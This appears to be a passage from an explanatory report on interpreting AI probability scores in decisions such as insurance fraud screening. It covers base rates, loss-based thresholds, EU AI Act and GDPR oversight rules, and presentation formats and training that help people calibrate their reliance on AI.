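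Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 16% still accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 16%. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of belief does not involve accepting a hypothesis about that degree. Jeffrey seems right about a person's own beliefs, but a published figure also depends on choices about data and methods.

Douglas (2000) discusses those choices in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. In a study of dioxin, a toxic chemical, pathologists examined slides of rats' livers, and experts who later looked at the same slides counted different numbers of tumours. They had to class borderline slides as cancerous, which risks needless regulation, or as harmless, which risks leaving people exposed. A scientist who only reports a probability has made many such choices before calculating it.

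The insurer faces the same problem with its old claims. Suppose investigators find 200 clear frauds a year and leave another 100 claims unresolved. Counting the unresolved claims as fraud raises the base rate from 2% to 3%. If the likelihood ratio stays at 9, the chance that the stolen-car claim is fraudulent rises from 16% to 22%.

*In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (Betz, 2013) replies to this kind of argument that scientists can hedge their claims until no reasonable doubt remains, for example by giving a range or stating what a figure assumes. The insurer's analysts could report "16% if we count only proven fraud, 22% if we also count the unresolved claims". Both figures are above the 9% threshold, so the handler would not need to choose between them. When the range straddles the threshold, hedging fails and someone has to decide how to count the doubtful cases.

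The probability a machine learning model reports can already reflect the losses from each kind of error. Karaca (2021) argues in *Values and Inductive Risk in Machine Learning Modelling* that developers of classifiers make social value judgements when they choose how much each kind of error counts in training. Suppose the developers of the fraud tool make each missed fraud count ten times as much as a false alarm. The model will then tend to display odds about ten times too high, so a claim with a true probability of 16% will show about 65%. A handler who compares 65% with a threshold that already includes the losses will count them twice. If the developers disclose the weighting, the insurer can divide the odds by ten to recover the 16%.

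Jeffrey's division of labour can therefore work for AI tools, but only if the makers keep the losses out of the probability and disclose how they counted doubtful cases. It can't work with an alert that gives no number, like the one at Kenwood.

### What to leave to the system

An insurer has good reason to let software apply the threshold. Once the insurer has put its losses in writing, a computer can compare every claim with the right threshold, including the different thresholds for large and small claims. People are less consistent, as Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein show in *Noise* (2021). They describe an insurance company that asked its claims adjusters to assess the same cases. Two adjusters' estimates typically differed by 43% of their average, while executives had expected about 10%. A written rule treats similar customers alike, and customers and regulators can inspect and dispute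 its figures, which they can't do with a handler's private sense of when a claim looks bad enough.

To write the losses down, the insurer must also decide whose losses count. Most of the €20,000 loss from a wrongful refusal falls on the customer. If the insurer counted only its own share, say €3,000, the threshold for refusing a claim would drop from 91% to 60%. The insurer would then refuse a claim with a 70% chance of fraud, even though paying is the better choice when everyone's losses are counted.

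An AI system could suggest values for these losses, perhaps by analysing complaints and court awards, but the insurer could not check them as it checks the fraud probabilities. Investigators can find out whether a claim was fraudulent, but no later event will show that an honest customer's hardship should be valued at €20,000 rather than €3,000, so people with the authority to answer for that judgement have to make it.

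The insurer can safely let software calculate the probabilities, compare them with the threshold and take any action that is easy to reverse. The software might pay every small claim below 9% without a handler, run the €20 search when it is worth the price, and send the rest to investigators. But a person should hear from the customer before the insurer refuses them, because a wrong refusal does so much harm and the customer may have an explanation that is not in the file. That person can also notice losses that nobody foresaw, such as when a customer needs the car to get to dialysis.

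Designers can also take over the choice without telling anyone, by inflating the displayed probability. Cen and colleagues imagine a tool that raises a patient's displayed risk from 0.7 to 0.9 because the doctor tends to advise against surgery. The patient never learns that diet and exercise have a fair chance of working for someone who keeps to them. If a new study changes the doctor's views, the tool will keep correcting for the old ones until it learns the new ones.

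### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk systems, leaves the choice of threshold to the people who use a system. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output, disregard that output, and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the article generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

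These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation adopted in July 2026, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and, according to the trade association Leaseurope (2026), on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The regulation also softened a general duty on training. Companies used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge.

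An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already covers some decisions based on probabilities. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) considered whether a probability can itself be such a decision.

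SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay loans by comparing them with groups of people with similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked what information SCHUFA held about her, it gave her the score and a rough outline of the method. It refused to disclose the factors behind the score and their weights, citing trade secrecy, and said its customers made the actual decisions.

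SCHUFA's defence, that it only supplies the probability and someone else decides, resembles Jeffrey's position. The German court that referred the case saw a gap in this arrangement. The agency would not have to explain the decision because it had not made it, and the lender could not explain the score because it did not know how the agency had calculated it.

The CJEU ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it, as quoted by the law firm Michalsons, to establish, carry out or end a contract. The ruling relied on how lenders used the score. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, the court accepted as fact that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". If lenders had often approved loans despite poor scores, producing the score might not have counted as a decision.

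Automated decisions of this kind are unlawful in principle, even if nobody complains, according to A&O Shearman's *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision-making under the GDPR*. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The CJEU sent the case back to the German court to examine whether German law provided a valid exception.

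The ruling concerned credit scores, but its reasoning probably extends to the insurer's tool. If an outside company supplies the fraud score and handlers refuse nearly every claim above 90%, the company may be making automated decisions about customers it has never dealt with. An exception might apply, because the GDPR's preamble mentions fraud monitoring as something a law may authorise. Having a handler who only clicks "confirm" would make little difference, because guidance that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018 requires more than token involvement from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

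## Presenting probabilities and learning to read them

Someone who designs the insurer's claims screen or trains its handlers can prevent misreadings in two ways: change what the screen shows, or teach handlers to read it. A handler who sees "90% likely fraudulent" needs five skills:

- naming the event: knowing what the insurer counts as fraud, and among which claims
- asking for a track record: finding out how often claims with this score proved fraudulent
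- adjusting for the base rate: turning a figure from a balanced test into one for claims of which only 2% are fraudulent
- knowing their own accuracy: learning how often their suspicions prove right
- setting a threshold: deciding how probable fraud must be before they act

Handlers don't have to work out which event a probability refers to if the screen states it. The designer can replace "fraudulent" with "an investigator would record this claim as fraudulent". Without such a label, readers supply their own meaning. In Warren and colleagues' interviews, chatbot users understood "85%" in four different ways. The other skills are harder to build into a label.

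### Whole numbers instead of percentages

According to *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, one of the most thoroughly tested ways to help people with base rates is to use natural frequencies, which are whole-number counts of cases. The standard example is a breast cancer screening problem. In percentages, 1% of women have cancer, 80% of those with cancer test positive, and 9.6% of those without it also test positive. The task is to find the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer.

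*Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* gives the same problem in whole numbers, using a rewording by the psychologists Gigerenzer and Hoffrage. Of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 women without cancer, 950 also test positive. So 80 of the 1,030 women who test positive have cancer, or about 8%.

People solve Bayesian reasoning problems more often when the problems use whole numbers instead of percentages, but most still get them wrong. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, cite a meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs in which 4% of people solved the problems in percentages and 24% in whole numbers. In Weber, Binder and Krauss's own study, many of those who failed had turned the whole numbers back into percentages before calculating. *Numeracy frequency and Bayesian reasoning*,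 a study of 342 college students, found that whole numbers helped mainly the students who were already good with numbers.

The advantage of whole numbers over percentages also depends on how both are presented. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016), a conference summary covering 90 comparisons from 30 papers, reports a smaller gap when both versions include a picture, and when both use a "short menu", which gives the combined figures directly. For the insurer, a short menu in percentages would say that 4.64% of claims score 90% and that 0.72% of claims both score 90% and are fraudulent. People then need only one division (0.72 ÷ 4.64 = 15.5%), so part of the benefit of whole numbers seems to come from leaving people less to calculate.

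Training can add a lot to the benefit of changing the format. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* describes a study of 160 gynaecologists in which 21% could work out the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer before training, and 87% could after learning to translate percentages into whole numbers. This shows that doctors can learn the method, but not that they still use it a year later or apply it outside medicine.

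An insurer that knows the counts can do the arithmetic for its handlers. If it tells them that 72 of the 464 claims a year with this score are fraudulent, they don't have to adjust the score. They need to know how to adjust it when the counts no longer apply, for example after a flood has delayed everyone's paperwork.

### Words and explanations

In an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people's confidence fell when a chatbot expressed doubt in the first person, with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". A hedge therefore helps only to the extent that it matches how often the chatbot is wrong. The designer of the insurer's chatbot could reserve "I'm not sure, but" for policy questions with scores in a range where tests found many errors, and add the count, as in "answers like this one were right in 12 of 20 tests". The count is also clearer than the phrase alone, because people give very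 different percentages for the same phrase.

A longer explanation can help more than a number if the reader can check it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared explanations with numbers on two kinds of problem. In both experiments the AI was right 60% of the time, and each group had 20 people.

| What people saw | Visual puzzles | Legal entrance exam questions |
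|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24.6% | not tested |
| AI's answer only | 53.5–60.5% in all groups with AI | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 60.5% | 47.0% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 53.5–60.5% in all groups with AI | 72.5% |

On the visual puzzles, the differences between the groups with AI could easily be due to chance. On the exam questions, which test logical reasoning in words, only the people who read the AI's explanations did better than the AI alone. Those who read explanations written by experts scored 55.5%. The results may differ between the tasks because readers can follow a verbal argument step by step and find the gap in it, but it is hard to check a verbal description of a visual pattern against the pattern itself.

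Even with the explanations, people corrected fewer than half of the AI's errors on the exam. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people solving visual puzzles became more confident after reading or seeing an explanation, but no more accurate. For the insurer, the most useful explanation is one the handler can check against the file, such as "reported nine days late". It also shows that the score already includes the delay, so the handler is less likely to count it twice.

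### Coarse bands

A designer can also show less information. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) replaced an AI's probability with a message that said only whether it was above a cut-off, chosen to offset people's mistakes.

Showing a range instead of an exact probability can lead to a better decision, as in this invented loan application. The AI puts the chance of repayment at 55%, the specialist's own estimate is 35%, and the loan should be approved if the chance is above 50%. Suppose the AI has already used everything the specialist knows, so 55% is correct. A specialist who averages the two numbers gets 45% and wrongly refuses the loan. If the screen shows only "above 50%", and scores in that range average 75%, the specialist averages 75% and 35%, gets 55% and approves it.

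The message can also do harm. If the AI's figure is 95% and the specialist's impression is 10%, the average is 52.5%, which leads to an approval. If the AI's figure is 75% instead, the average is 42.5%, which leads to a refusal. Whether the message helps overall depends on which situation is more common.

The experiment's 150 participants, all loan officers, underwriters or processors, reviewed simplified versions of real applications and earned 10 cents for each correct decision. Those who saw a message with a cut-off of 50% were four percentage points more accurate than those who saw the probability, and six points more accurate than those without AI. They also decided about 7% faster than people who saw the probability. The four-point gain closed 40% of the accuracy gap between people who saw the full probability and an ideal reader. Cut-offs of 30% and 70% gave worse results than 50%,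 so dividing scores into bands at convenient points is not enough.

The right cut-off was 50% because both kinds of mistake were equally bad. The insurer's cut-off would have to change with the size of the claim.

The loan specialists also had no useful information that the AI lacked, whereas claims handlers often do. Suppose the screen shows "below the threshold: pay" for two claims, one with a 1% chance of fraud and one with 8%. The handler knows that a set of keys is missing in both cases, which multiplies the odds of fraud by four. The chance of fraud rises to about 4% for the first claim, which the handler should still pay, and to 26% for the second, which needs an investigation. A handler who sees only the band can't tell the two claims apart. Bands therefore suit routine claims that handlers decide from the file, but handlers should still be able to see the number when they have evidence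 of their own.

The message "above 50%" is true, unlike an inflated probability. But people who see it don't have to set a threshold themselves, so they get no practice for cases without such a message.

### Showing a track record

The simplest track record is a system's overall accuracy, but it seems to help little on its own. In the income-prediction experiment by Behzad and colleagues, 272 people each judged 40 cases, and the AI was right about 32 (80%). All participants learned after each decision whether they had been right.

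| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction, and a statement that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction, the 80% figure and the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did reliably better than people without AI. A figure of 80% that is the same for every case can't help anyone decide which eight predictions to reject. It did raise the odds that people followed the AI by about 31% compared with seeing the prediction alone.

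*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), an article for doctors by the same researchers and a colleague at a medical centre, recommends showing a system's performance on similar past cases and calls this especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. The experiment's results support a weaker conclusion. Plain confidence scores helped about as much as accuracy on similar cases. When the AI was wrong but confident, both displays made people more likely to follow it than seeing only the prediction did. The odds were about 2.8 times as high with confidence scores and 1.9 times as high with similar cases, a difference that could be chance. When the AI was wrong and the display showed a low figure, both displays made people less likely to follow it, with odds about 40 to 45% lower.

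The researchers chose the cases so that the figures were misleading for four of the AI's eight errors. Both displays therefore helped people to the extent that the figures were right. Behzad and colleagues did not test whether people judged incomes better once the display was gone. Other evidence on confidence scores is mixed. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023) also found a small gain in accuracy over the prediction alone. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) found no significant gain among 94 people, though a study of that size could easily miss an improvement of three or four points.

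An insurer that shows handlers the results for similar claims should give the counts as well as the share. If ten of 40 late theft reports with a score of 90% proved fraudulent, the share is 25%, but the 95% interval runs from 14% to 40%. A handler who sees "10 of 40" has at least a hint of this uncertainty, which a handler who sees only "25%" would miss.

### Learning to correct an AI's confidence

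If the displayed confidence is wrong in a consistent way, people can learn through practice to correct for it. In an experiment from *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people saw moving coloured dots for one second, then an AI's answer about which colour was most common and its confidence in that answer. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out whether it was. The colours were in fact equally common, so only the confidence figure could help. The AI was right half the time, and each participant saw one of four versions. In the reversed version, high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong.

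| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 rounds | Last 10 of 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers described the learning with a formula in log odds, the logarithm of the odds:

log odds a person gives the AI = trust + sensitivity × log odds of the displayed confidence

After each answer, the person adjusts both trust and sensitivity in proportion to how surprising the result was. People using the overconfident AI learned to discount its less confident answers without dismissing the confident ones. Their average trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9, and their sensitivity rose from roughly 0.5 to 2.8. Someone with those average values would at first take a displayed 60% as a 70% chance of being right, and by the end as about a one-in-three chance. They would take 80% as about 80% at first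 and close to 90% at the end.

Some people did not adjust to the reversed AI. Over the last 20 rounds, 44% of that group were still right no more than 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Learners and non-learners both began by assuming that higher confidence meant a better answer. When the AI was wrong, the learners changed their sensitivity to its confidence about 30 times as fast as the non-learners did. The non-learners ended up treating the AI's confidence as meaningless, which is safer than believing it but wastes the information. The formula identifies the slow learners but doesn't explain why they were slow.

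This result is more hopeful than that of Li, Yang and colleagues, whose participants gained nothing from being told that an AI was overconfident. But the tasks differed, and in *Learning to Trust* people had no judgement of their own to combine with the AI's. The practice took about nine minutes, and the researchers did not test whether the learning lasted or carried over to another AI.

The insurer's handlers won't learn this way from ordinary work, because they may wait months for the result of an investigation. Practising on closed claims can give them feedback immediately. Fifty claims picked at random would include only about one fraud, so handlers would learn little about high scores, but fifty claims that scored 90% would include about eight frauds. The trainer should keep the natural proportion of fraud within each score, because a set in which half the claims are fraudulent would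 teach handlers that 90% of the claims scoring 90% are fraudulent.

### Learning how often one is right

People who use an AI's probabilities also need to know when to trust their own judgment. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), people judging skin-cancer cases on their own were right only 53% of the time, far less often than the AI. The AI's advice improved their answers when it was right and worsened them when it was wrong. People with so little skill at a task can't correct many of the AI's errors, however clearly a screen shows its uncertainty.

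A system could estimate the user's accuracy as well as its own. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) tested displays of this kind with 289 people, but, as Ma and colleagues note, some of them doubted the system's estimate of their ability. Ma and colleagues therefore tried to improve people's own sense of how often they were right. Their 241 participants predicted incomes without AI, in one of four groups:

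- People in one group had to name a reason why their prediction might be wrong.
- Another group could bet coins on each prediction.
- A third group first practised on 20 cases, learning after each whether they had been right and whether their confidence had been too high or too low, and then saw a summary.
- A control group received no help.

Giving reasons and practising with feedback both brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy, but betting did not. People found giving reasons more demanding. The control group was the worst calibrated, yet it rated its own confidence as more appropriate than the reasons and feedback groups rated theirs, so handlers' own impressions are a poor guide to who needs training.

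In a further experiment, 117 people made a prediction, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and then made a final decision. Those who had practised with feedback rejected correct advice less often than the others and were more accurate than the AI alone, which was right 75% of the time. They followed wrong advice about as often as the others. They made more errors than the others when the AI was confident but wrong, or unsure but right, because they more often went with whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI. They had also seen 20 more cases with the answers, so part of their gain may come from practice at predicting incomes.

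Cau and Spano (2025), in *Beyond Awareness*, tested similar feedback on 159 people and found less benefit. The group that then worked without AI was right 62.3% of the time during the feedback and 60.4% on the next 20 cases, and its expected calibration error stayed at 0.19. Groups that received AI help improved, but mainly by moving towards the AI's answers and confidence. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Ma and colleagues compared people who had feedback with people who had none, while Cau and Spano compared the same people during and after feedback, on different cases.

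Showing people an AI's probabilities may also teach them to estimate probabilities better themselves. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the chance that a white blood cell was of a type that can indicate cancer. They practised with the right answers, then with an AI's output, and finally worked alone. The AI was right about 94% of the time for every group. One group saw its original, overly cautious probabilities, another saw well-calibrated ones, and a third saw only its classifications.

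Only the group with the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. The average squared gap between its stated probabilities and the actual results fell from 0.063 to 0.041. At first, the novices gave nearly half of the cells a probability of at most 10% or at least 90%, although they were right only about 70% of the time. An accurate AI's calibrated probabilities are mostly near 0 or 100%, so they didn't show novices how to express doubt. The cautious AI's probabilities did, but novices learned only to be less sure in general, not to recognize which cells were hard. Accuracy rose by about three points in all three groups.

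The researchers suggest keeping the calibrated probability available and labelling any adjusted figure as a teaching aid, so that users are not misled. An insurer whose tool displays many extreme scores risks the opposite effect. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment in which people's self-confidence moved towards the AI's and stayed there after the AI was removed. Feedback only partly reduced the effect.

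In all these experiments on people's self-confidence, the final test came in the same session and on the same task as the training. Most of the earlier research that Dreyfuss and Hoong review found that training against errors of judgement works only if it is extensive, and then mainly in the subject people trained in. The insurer should therefore test handlers again after some months, and separately for car thefts and burst pipes. Estimating one person's calibration often takes 100 or more judgements, so a handler's early results should not count for much.

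### A checklist for the insurer

The table applies these steps to the €2,000 stolen-car claim.

| Check | At the insurer |
|---|---|
| Does the screen name the event and the cases? | "An investigator would record fraud", among this insurer's own claims |
| Has someone corrected the score for the base rate? | The 90% from the balanced test becomes 16% |
| Does the screen show counts? | 72 of 464 claims a year; the insurer replaces this projection with real results as claims close |
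| Can handlers see what the score already includes? | The sum, the delay and the customer's history, but not the keys or rumours about a garage |
| Do handlers judge first? | The score appears after the handler has written down an estimate |
| Does the screen show the threshold and the losses behind it? | 9% for investigating, from a €200 investigation and a €2,000 loss |
| Is the action clear? | Investigate; nobody refuses the claim before hearing from the customer |
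| Have handlers practised on closed claims? | At least 50 high-scoring claims in their natural mix, with the result after each |
| Do handlers know their own record? | A summary of their first judgements, once there are about 100 with known outcomes |
| When does the insurer check again? | After some months, and whenever the tool, the mix of claims or the methods of fraud change |

Instead of "90% likely fraudulent", the screen could then show: "About 16 in 100 claims with this score turn out to be fraudulent (72 of 464 a year). The score already takes the late report into account. A €2,000 claim is worth investigating if its chance of fraud is above 9 in 100."
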